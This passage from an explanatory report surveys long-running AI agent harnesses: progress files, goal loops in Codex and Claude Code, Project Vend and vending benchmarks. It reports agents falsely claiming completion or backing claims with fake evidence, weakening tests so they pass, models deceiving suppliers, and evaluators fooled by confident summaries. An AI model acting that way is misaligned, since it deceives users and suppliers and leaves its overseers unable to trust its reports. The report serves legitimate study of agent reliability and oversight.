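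A preference shift is a harder test for repetition. If a reminder to leave the public interface unchanged appears close to the colleague's request for a new argument on `export_invoice`, the migration agent may give that limit more weight. But the stock-market agents drifted even though their goal was in the system prompt at every step, so a model that has both the limit and the request in its context may still act on the request. Neither the SWE-agent experiment nor Mehta and Datta's tests included messages arguing for a different goal. A developer could test whether repetition helps by repeating the limit just after the colleague's comment in some runs but not in others.

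## Files that carry work from one session to the next

Reminders can keep a plan in view during a session, but a new session starts without the plan unless the agent saved it earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a set of files that let a coding agent work on one project over many sessions.

Compaction had not been enough. When given only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website, agents running Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole application at once. They often ran out of context halfway, and the agent in the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

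### What the first session writes

The scaffold gives the first session its own prompt, which asks the model to prepare the project for later sessions. Anthropic calls this the initializer agent, although, as ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes, it is the same agent as in later sessions with different instructions. It creates four things:

- The feature list breaks the user's request into requirements that the agent can test. For the chat website, there were over 200.
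- The setup script, `init.sh`, starts the application, so later sessions don't have to work out how.
- The progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, is a log of what each session has done.
- The initial commit is the first saved version of the project in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Later sessions can read the history or restore an earlier version.

Each item in the feature list has a category, a description, test steps and a field called `passes`, which starts as false. For the invoice library, an item might look like this:

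```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "test_export.py runs on the new framework",
  "steps": [
    "Run test_export.py with the new framework",
    "Check that all its tests pass",
    "Compare the public functions with the original"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Because this item includes the comparison, an agent that added the colleague's argument to `export_invoice` would find out at the 23rd file instead of at the end of the migration.

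Later sessions should set `passes` to true once a feature works, but their prompt tells them that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text documents. But Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who work at Anthropic, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent such edits. To enforce the rule, the scaffold would need a program that rejects changes to any field except `passes`.

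### What each later session does

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the progress file and the Git history.
2. It chooses the most important feature that doesn't yet pass.
3. It runs `init.sh` and tests the application's basic functions. On the chat website, it sends a message and checks for a reply.
4. It builds the chosen feature.
5. It tests the feature as a user would, by controlling a web browser.
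6. It commits the code, sets `passes` to true and updates the progress file.

The early test matters because an agent that builds on a broken application can make the damage worse. Each part of the design addresses a particular failure:

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts everything at once | One feature per session, chosen from the list |
| A session leaves half-finished, unexplained code | Commits, the progress file and the test at the start of the next session |
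| A later session declares the project finished too early | A list in which every feature starts as failing |
| The agent marks a feature as working without using it | Written test steps and a browser |
| Each session has to work out how to start the application | `init.sh` |

Anthropic reported large improvements, but ZenML points out that Anthropic gave no figures for features completed, bugs or costs. The browser tool couldn't show the agent the browser's built-in alert windows, so features that used them had more bugs.

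The routine is slow. The demonstration program *autonomous coding* follows this pattern with a list of 200 features, and each session after the first takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, completing the list would take about 17 to 50 hours.

Anthropic now recommends a similar routine for its memory tool. The tool's standard instructions tell the model to save its progress as it works and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. An agent that waited until the end of a session to save its notes would lose them if it ran out of context first.

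### Parts that newer models no longer needed

In March 2026, Anthropic described a version with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it in a browser and reports faults. The agents communicate through files.

The planner describes what the product should do but leaves most technical details open, because a mistake in them would spread to all later work. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the earlier list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions. In the new version, the generator and evaluator instead agreed on tests just before each stage of work, which Anthropic calls a sprint. One sprint, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

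Anthropic then simplified the design as its models improved:

| | November 2025 | March 2026, with Opus 4.5 | March 2026, with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detailed feature list | General specification, with tests agreed for each sprint | General specification |
| Division of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | One long build |
| Context | Fresh for each session | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
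| Separate evaluator | None | After each sprint | After the build |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed fresh sessions because compaction alone didn't stop it from wrapping up too early. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, though in their talk Prabaker and Wilson date the improvement to Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, the generator also worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The planner was still useful, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator was worth using only on tasks that the generator couldn't do reliably alone.

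These conclusions come from an engineer who removed one part at a time and tried out the finished programs. For the game maker, the full design cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game responded to the keyboard and the single agent's did not. A few comparisons can show that a project succeeded without fresh sessions or sprints, but not how often projects would succeed that way. Every version also kept the files. Prabaker and Wilson say that the scaffold regularly copied the original specification into the generator's and evaluator's sessions, so a continuous session still depended on a stored goal.

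### The Ralph loop

The developer Geoffrey Huntley uses a much simpler scaffold, named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduces it to one line:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line starts a coding agent with the text of `PROMPT.md`, waits for it to finish and starts a new one with the same prompt. In each round, the agent reads the project's specifications and a plan called `fix_plan.md`. It chooses the most important item, completes it, runs the tests, updates the plan and commits the result. Huntley usually allows only one item per round because results get worse as the context fills up. He accepts that rereading the specifications every round uses extra tokens.

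Huntley treats the plan as disposable. When the agent goes off track, he often deletes the plan and has the agent write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. In the prompt for this step, he warns that the existing plan "may be incorrect". The specifications record the goal and come from a long conversation between the user and the model before building starts. However, the building prompt lets the agent change them if it finds inconsistencies.

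A mistake in the specifications can waste a lot of work. Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language and noticed only after a month that one specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes having the agent turn half a page of notes into specifications for a productivity app, then build the app. Dex didn't read the specifications first. They turned out to be far from what Dex had wanted, and the app was poor.

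The agent can also misread the state of the project. If its search misses an existing function, it may write that function again, so Huntley instructs it in the prompt not to assume that code is missing. He recommends the loop only for new projects and wouldn't use it on an existing codebase such as the invoice library.

Huntley's one-line loop has no stopping condition. *Ralph*, a later implementation, starts a fresh agent each round but stops when every item in a requirements file is complete. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, runs in one session with compaction. When the agent tries to stop, a hook sends it the same prompt again, until it outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Dex argues that the plugin misses the point of the technique, which is to divide the work into small pieces with separate contexts.

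### Fresh starts compared with compaction

Starting a new session removes the old transcript, including any bad habits the model might imitate. Many newer models in the stock-market experiments drifted from their goal after being given such a transcript, so a model that starts a new session and reads only the goal might do better than one that continues the old conversation. It would also read the goal's original wording, whereas a summary can leave out constraints.

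But a fresh start doesn't undo earlier work. A new fund manager would inherit the wrong stocks. If an earlier session had added the folder argument to `export_invoice`, it would still be in the code when the next session began. If the progress file also listed the argument as completed work, the agent might add it to `import_invoice` for consistency.

An agent that starts fresh also loses any decision that nobody wrote down, like the one that Woolford and Suzuki's agent lost in compaction. A summary might preserve such a decision by luck, but after a fresh start the agent can recover it only from the files. Huntley addresses this by having the agent write down why each test matters, because an agent in a later session might otherwise delete a test without knowing its purpose.

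Prabaker and Wilson would choose between the two methods by testing them on the intended task. For the invoice library, the safest arrangement would be a fresh session, a goal record that the agent can't edit, and a comparison of the public functions at the start. The comparison would catch an inherited mistake that the progress file lists as finished work.

### InfiAgent's test of file-based memory

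Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, rebuilt the agent's context from files at every step. If *Fₜ* is the set of files at step *t*, the context is

*cₜ* = *g*(*Fₜ*, last *k* actions)

where *g* is a fixed procedure for selecting what to show the model, and *k* is a small number such as 10. Plans, results and progress markers stay in the files, so the context doesn't grow with the length of the task. To read a long document, the agent calls a separate model that returns only the answer to a question about it.

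The researchers gave agents a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarize and score for relevance. They measured coverage, the number of papers whose summary contained at least one statement drawn from the paper's content rather than its title or publication details. In an ablation, they replaced the file-based state with a compressed history in the prompt.

| Agent | Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
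|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent | GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 80 | 67.1 |
| InfiAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |
| InfiAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |
| Without file-based state | GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Without file-based state | Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 25 | 21.1 |
| Without file-based state | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 77 | 27.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 80 | 29.1 |

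The two larger models covered every paper in every run when they had files, and about a quarter to a third of the papers on average when they didn't. Yu and colleagues conclude that compression can't fully replace stored state. They also describe the results without files as highly variable, which is true mainly of Claude. Gemini did badly every time without files, and the small GPT-OSS-20B varied most when it had them.

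Claude Code can also read and write files, but it did little better than the ablated agent running the same model. Access to files may not be enough if the scaffold doesn't make the model use them, but the researchers caution that commercial agents may also stop early to save time or money. Another coding agent, Cursor, covered one paper on average with Claude and almost none with Gemini, which looks more like stopping early than forgetting.

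The task suits file-based memory unusually well, since an agent mainly has to know which of 80 similar items it has finished. Coverage doesn't measure the quality of the summaries, and false statements in the files can mislead later steps. The result is strong evidence that files help an agent track its progress, but it provides no evidence about whether they help when someone argues for a different goal.

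### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to avoid bankruptcy while choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers. Customers who wanted a bargain could give it reasons to abandon that goal. The full history wouldn't fit in its context, so it kept notes on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

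The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave products away and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because staff made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

This reversal could be forgetting, a preference shift or both. Anthropic found that memory was a serious problem in the first phase, but also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius had saved the plan in its notes. The notes weren't always accurate, and at one point they described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

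Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius received a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a tool for setting reminders, and an inventory that always showed each item's cost. It could also collect payment before ordering a product. A new procedure required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to an institution's memory.

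The procedure was only an instruction in the prompt. Claudius's purchases were more tightly controlled, because it had no access to a payment system and had to go through a human.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But this agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A target against discounts evidently didn't make the agents less generous, since they gave money back in other ways. The two agents ran on the same model, so they probably shared weaknesses.

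Weeks with losses became rare in the second phase, but the agents still made serious mistakes. They nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions, and Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive. A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* went worse, and Futurism reports that the shop was ruined after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

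The improvement can't be credited to better records alone, because the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of shops all changed during the project, and staff gradually grew tired of asking for discounts.

### Vending-Bench and newer tests

A simulation makes it easier to compare models under similar conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock, was simple, but performance often got worse over long runs.

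In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. According to a summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agents have tools for notes and reminders, and the scaffold trims their context to 69,000 tokens. A run produces at least 60 million tokens, so an agent can't keep most of its history in context.

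Andon Labs' results from September 2026 include:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

All of these agents made a profit over the year, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, roughly four times the best agent's result.

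A low balance doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lost track of its goal. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognized the test, suspected that complaints and supplier failures were traps, and, apparently out of caution, placed small orders and bargained weakly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, makes the general point that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

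Writing a policy down also makes it easier for an agent to later repeat behaviour its user wouldn't want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. Most new businesses would struggle to make a profit in just over three days, so these losses are weak evidence of whether the agents could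 pursue a goal for months.

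## Goal records and the power to close them

A simulated year of running a vending machine ends by itself, but for most long tasks somebody has to decide when the work is finished. Huntley's one-line loop has no check for this, and Anthropic's early coding agents sometimes decided too soon that they were done. Codex and Claude Code now each have a `/goal` command, which stores what the user wants and restarts the agent whenever it stops, until the goal is closed. The model doing the work can close the goal in Codex, while a second model decides when to close it in Claude Code.

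### The goal as a state machine

OpenAI introduced goal mode in version 0.128.0 of Codex's command-line program. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes it as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. The feature left its experimental stage on 21 May 2026 (gihyo.jp, 2026).

The goal belongs to a thread, a conversation that the user can close and resume later. Codex stores it in a database outside the conversation, with at most one goal per thread. Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, describes the goal as a state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. The record contains the objective, its status, an optional token budget, and the tokens and time used so far. By late May 2026 there were six statuses:

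| Status | Meaning | Who normally sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent should keep working | The user, or the model if the user asks it to create a goal |
| Paused | The work has stopped for now | The user |
| Blocked | The agent can't continue without help | The model |
| Complete | The agent has achieved the objective | The model |
| Budget-limited | The goal's token budget has run out | The scaffold |
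| Usage-limited | Codex has hit a limit on the user's usage | The scaffold |

A turn, in both products, is everything the agent does between receiving a message and giving its final reply, which can include dozens of tool calls. In outline, Codex does the following:

```
when a turn ends:
    add its tokens and time to the goal's totals
    if there is a budget and tokens used ≥ budget:
        status ← budget-limited
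    if status is active
       and no user message is waiting
       and no other work is running
       and the agent is not in Plan mode:
        start a new turn with the stored objective
```

(In Plan mode, Codex proposes work without carrying it out.) The new turn begins with a hidden message that contains the objective, the remaining budget and instructions for continuing. Codex re-injects the objective from a stored original, so compaction can't remove or reword it. According to an analysis of the code on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, compaction keeps only a summary and up to about 20,000 tokens of recent user messages. Unlike a Ralph loop, Codex continues in the same thread, so any bad habits in the transcript can carry over.

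Analyses of the code differ, partly because OpenAI kept changing it. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the April version, in which a goal could have four statuses and the model could set only "complete". In that version, resuming a thread also reactivated a paused goal. Since version 0.133.0, the goal stays paused unless the user chooses otherwise, according to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026).

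As a safeguard, Codex doesn't start another automatic turn if the last one made no tool calls, according to gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's guide *Using Goals in Codex*. patleeman found a flag for this in the April code. In the May code, the CSDN analysis found a comment describing the rule but no separate flag, so it is unclear how later versions apply it.

### What the model can change in Codex

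OpenAI instructs the model to create a goal only on explicit request, and creation fails if the thread already has one. The model can update a goal's status only to "complete" or "blocked". It can't use its goal tools to pause the goal, raise its budget or reword the objective.

If the user edits an active goal, Codex tells the model that the new objective replaces the old one and to avoid work that serves only the old one. In the stock-market experiments, some models kept pursuing their old goal after an unannounced edit to the system prompt. Announcing the change should at least make it harder for the model to miss.

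The power to mark a goal complete matters most. gu-log stresses that evidence, not the model's impression, should settle whether the work is done. OpenAI's continuation prompt requires the model to derive every requirement from the objective, find evidence for each and treat uncertain evidence as a failure. The prompt adds that "the audit must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

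However, according to the CSDN analysis, the model does this audit itself. When it sets the status to "complete", the program records the change without checking the evidence. OpenAI tells users that Codex will stop "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", which is consistent with this reading.

The rule for giving up works the same way. The model should mark a goal as blocked only if the same obstacle has stopped it for at least three turns in a row, but Codex doesn't count the turns. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, by 60ke, includes a small demonstration program that rejects the first two attempts to mark a goal as blocked, whereas Codex itself would accept the first.

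Codex also doesn't store a list of requirements like Anthropic's feature list. Instead, the model works out the requirements from the objective again in each turn. This makes an early misreading less likely to become permanent, but leaves no lasting record of which requirements the agent has already checked.

### Why an exhausted budget is not completion

Codex charges a goal for new input and for output, but not for input that it can reuse from an earlier call:

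tokens used = Σ (input − reused input + output)

A call with 60,000 input tokens, 58,000 of them reused, and 1,000 output tokens adds 3,000 tokens to the total. When the total reaches the budget, the scaffold changes the status to "budget-limited" and prompts the model to start no substantial new work, summarize its progress and list what remains.

An example goal in OpenAI's guide is to bring a checkout page's p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, below 120 milliseconds while all correctness tests keep passing. If the latency has fallen from 180 to 130 milliseconds when the budget runs out, the agent has made progress but hasn't reached the goal. It also hasn't reached the goal at 110 milliseconds if a correctness test fails.

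A separate status for an exhausted budget keeps whoever uses the result next from mistaking unfinished work for finished work. If the invoice migration ran out of tokens after 31 files and was recorded as "complete", the user might remove the old framework while nine files still needed it. The scaffold can detect an exhausted budget by arithmetic, without the model's judgement. OpenAI also instructs the model not to mark a goal complete just because the budget is nearly gone, but nothing in the program prevents the model from doing so.

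### Claude Code's separate evaluator

In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the first instruction. After each turn, the scaffold sends the condition and the conversation so far to an evaluator, usually a smaller and faster model than the one doing the work. The evaluator gives a short reason and one of three verdicts, as Anthropic explains:

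- If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn, with the evaluator's reason as guidance.
- If the condition is met, the scaffold clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- If the condition is impossible to meet, the scaffold clears the goal and records a failure.

The command is built on a Stop hook, a check that runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. If the agent replies to the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, the scaffold stops the loop but does not clear the goal. Some errors, such as running out of credit, clear the goal without any verdict on the work.

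The evaluator can't run commands or open files, and it judges only what has appeared in the conversation. Suppose the condition for the invoice library is "all 40 test files pass and a comparison of public functions shows no difference". If the agent hasn't run the comparison, the evaluator should answer "not yet met", even if the public functions haven't changed. But if the agent writes "I compared the public functions and found no difference", the evaluator can't check the claim. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check whose output will appear in the conversation, such as a test command that must finish without errors.

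Anthropic suggests limiting a run by adding words such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Codex distinguishes reaching a limit from achieving the goal, but this wording does not. Read literally, the condition is met once the agent has used its 20 turns, so the record could show an unfinished migration as achieved. Resuming a session keeps the condition but resets the turn count, the timer and the starting point for counting tokens.

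Codex and Claude Code use two of the four main ways to decide that work is finished:

| Who or what decides | Evidence used | Typical mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Everything in its context | Accepting its own account of the work | Codex |
| An evaluator that reads the transcript | What the agent has displayed | Accepting a confident summary | Claude Code's `/goal` |
| A program that runs tests | The behaviour that the tests cover | Accepting errors that the tests don't cover | A script in a Stop hook |
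| An inspector of the saved result | The files and databases the agent leaves behind | Repeating the agent's misreading of the task | StateAct |

### How often agents wrongly report success

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents that have to keep building on their own code. The researchers labelled 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

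Agents reported completion without mentioning a problem in 73% of successful steps and 52% of failed ones. Such a report was therefore only about 1.4 times as common after a success as after a failure. If half of all steps succeeded, it would be right 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.52) ≈ 58% of the time.

The rate of false reports varies widely between tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control robots by writing code, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% and 26.8% with two scaffolds. The lower figure for Opus may be too low, because only 72% of attempts with that scaffold ended with a report, and a run that hits its budget limit first can't contain a false claim. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that command-line coding agents backed up a claim of success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs. *From Confident Closing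 to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion did so in 75.8% of their failures.

These figures are all shares of failed runs, but a user who has just read "the migration is complete" needs to know how often such claims are false. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 88% of its claims correct.

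Agents also keep working after they have reached the goal. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that in coding runs that ended in success, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct patch. Agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, but later edits sometimes broke the fix. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in a simulated environment 399 times but did not report success in 201 of those cases, usually continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. A loop like Codex's adds to the wasted work, because it keeps starting new turns until the model closes the goal or the loop hits a limit.

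### Evaluators and tests can inherit the agent's mistakes

A second model doesn't help much if it relies on the agent's description of the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also tested models as judges and found that they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where agents signal completion without writing such a message, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Code's evaluator was not among the judges tested, and it may have better evidence if the user has asked for test output.

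Running tests avoids this problem, but the result depends on who wrote the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own final tests passed, its code passed the researchers' hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Within the same tasks and stages, the rates were 52.9% after passing tests and 47.9% after failing ones, so the agent's own tests predicted the hidden results only weakly. Even with tests aimed at every stated criterion, the code passed the hidden tests in only 54.9% of cases.

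*Multi-step SWE* gives an example of how this happens. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but gave floats (elements that text wraps around) the wrong size. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. When an agent writes a test from its own misreading of the specification, a program with the same mistake will pass. In successful runs, the agent more often compared its program with an independent reference.

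OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends checking an agent's work against an independent reference. When a user had Codex translate the Rich library into the programming language Rust, the new version had to pass the library's original tests. Those tests existed before the agent started, so they couldn't contain its mistakes.

In the invoice library, the agent is rewriting the tests themselves, so it could make `test_export.py` pass by having it check less than before. A script in a Stop hook would therefore have to do more than run the new tests. For example, it could introduce a known error into the library and confirm that both the old and new tests detect it.

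### Inspecting what the agent saved

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for agents that use desktop programs. The agent mostly works on files and application databases through code, and only occasionally uses the screen. When it reports that it has finished, a separate model, the finish gate, inspects the result. The gate receives the user's original task and can look around the computer, but can't use the file editor. It never sees the agent's plan, history or explanation. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent back to work, for up to three rounds.

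In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, and an evaluator reading the transcript might have seen it and accepted the work. The gate checked the calendar's storage and found only eight.

The researchers tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The agent reported finishing 105 of them, and the gate's final verdicts were:

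| Gate's verdict | Task fully correct | Task not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The gate's rejections were nearly always right, but it accepted 68 of the 76 faulty results. Only 29% of the results it accepted were fully correct, compared with 28% of all 105 results, so its final verdict adds almost no information.

The gate was more useful for prompting second attempts. It sent the agent back on 28 tasks, six of which ended in full success. With the gate disabled, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks, which could be due to chance.

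The gate mainly misses wrong values. It can detect a spreadsheet that is missing, unsaved or in the wrong folder. But if the agent has misunderstood which rows to add up, the gate is likely to misinterpret the instructions in the same way and produce the same wrong total. Yang and colleagues judged that a structural check could have caught only 14 of the faulty results the gate accepted. Reasoning errors were the main cause in 38 of the 79 tasks that fell short.

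Checking the values again can still work when the mistake is an oversight rather than a shared misunderstanding. In a task with 40 sales leads, the gate worked out each lead's status from the source material, which showed that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email with the right answer.

For the invoice library, this kind of gate could find the new folder argument by comparing the public functions with the original, without reading any excuse for the change. It would be much less reliable at detecting that a converted test expects the wrong amount of tax.

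### One goal with two outcomes

A goal can also be hard to judge because it asks for two things that compete. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using Codex goals to audit zlib, a widely used data compression library. Patch the Planet is the company's joint project with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Codex kept returning to the parts of the code it had found first, so the engineers added a requirement for high coverage, meaning that the agent should examine more of the code. Codex then concentrated on coverage and became worse at finding bugs.

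The engineers solved this by splitting the work. They had Codex survey the code and pick the five most promising areas to attack. Each area got its own goal in a separate session, and a sixth session searched without an assigned area. Trail of Bits reports that this worked "drastically better", but gives no bug counts or costs for either method. Six sessions may also have had more computing time than one.

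A goal can still contain more than one requirement if each has a clear point at which it is satisfied. When two requirements are open-ended, like "find bugs" and "cover more code", the agent can always put more effort into one at the expense of the other. "Move the 40 files" and "leave the public interface unchanged" don't have this problem. OpenAI's guide recommends constraints of this kind, and suggests stating which files the agent may use and how it should choose its next step. XAI Router's *Codex Goals Guide* (2026), another summary of the guide, warns that an agent told only to "make the tests pass" may do so in a way the user wouldn't accept.

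### Persistence and fidelity

A goal loop keeps an agent working after it would otherwise have stopped. Whether the agent pursues what the user meant depends on the text of the goal and on whoever judges the result. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent has a similar loop, warns in its documentation that "the judge can only check what you told it to want".

Trail of Bits found that Codex, given the goal "find bugs in [X]", had no way to tell when it was done and kept reporting bugs of no practical importance. It also tended to skip parts of the code even when told to read all of it, so the engineers built a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read. They now have Codex look for lazy ways to satisfy a goal before the run starts, and rewrite the goal to exclude them.

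More persistence can even reduce fidelity. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and writes goals that tell the agent to keep looking. If the code has no bug of the kind described, the agent can satisfy such a goal only by reporting a false one. The company therefore had two models check every finding in its work on the Rust compiler before a person reviewed it.

The same could happen in the invoice library if the user wrote only "move the 40 test files and make them pass". An agent that might have stopped at `test_export.py` to ask about the failures would instead get another turn, and it could satisfy the goal by adding the colleague's argument to `export_invoice`. If the user includes the limit on the interface, Codex repeats it at the start of every automatic turn, which should prevent forgetting. A preference shift is still possible, because the model that reads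 the colleague's comment also decides whether the goal is complete. Claude Code uses a separate evaluator, but it reads the conversation, which includes the comment and the agent's reasons for following it, while a script that compares the public functions doesn't use either.

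## When an agent should keep its plan and when it should revise it

A goal loop keeps an agent working but doesn't determine whether it should keep its current plan. An agent that never reconsiders its plan may spend hours on steps that can no longer succeed, while one that reconsiders constantly wastes effort and has more chances to be diverted by whatever is in its context. Philosophers and computer scientists studied this trade-off decades before language-model agents existed.

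### Plans as limits on deliberation

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that practical reasoning depends on intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A person can want both to cook and to eat out on Saturday, but once they intend to cook, they have settled the question and have to buy the ingredients in time. As Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, an intention raises new questions about means and excludes conflicting options. It can still leave details open. For example, a migration plan can include "convert each test file" without fixing the order of the files.

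Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for software agents with limited computing power. Researchers later named the design IRMA. Its plans reduce the amount of reasoning an agent has to do, because a filter discards most options that conflict with them:

```
for each new option:
    if option is compatible with plan:
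        deliberate about option
    else if OVERRIDE(option):
        deliberate about option and plan
    else:
        ignore option
```

The override only reopens the question, and the agent may still keep its plan. Cariani therefore distinguishes reconsideration (reopening a decision) from revision (changing the plan and everything that depends on it).

The override has to take less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. As a result, it will sometimes reopen a good plan needlessly and sometimes ignore a better option. Bratman and colleagues didn't specify how the override should work. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.

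In the invoice library, the filter would discard the colleague's argument on `export_invoice` because it conflicts with the plan. But the patch would obviously save time, so an override of the kind Cariani proposes could make the agent consider it anyway. Deliberation might then reject it, but in a language-model agent, the comment may have already influenced the model that deliberates.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

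Bratman's work led to belief-desire-intention (BDI) software. A BDI agent stores what it takes to be true, what it would like to bring about and what it has committed to doing. Rao and Georgeff (1995) discuss such agents as a way to build systems for air traffic control, telecommunications and spacecraft.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave these agents a formal logic. It treats intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which makes it possible to define how firmly an agent holds on to them. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* distinguishes three strategies:

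| Commitment | When the agent drops an intention | Example in the invoice library |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | When it believes it has achieved it | Keeps trying to convert a test file that somebody has deleted |
| Single-minded | Also when it no longer believes it can achieve it | Gives up on the deleted file |
| Open-minded | Also when it no longer has the goal behind it | Stops converting files if the migration is no longer a goal |

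Rao and Georgeff also describe an earlier theory by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, which allows a "relativized" commitment. Under such a commitment, the agent keeps its goal until it achieves the goal, finds it impossible or comes to believe that a condition specified in advance is true.

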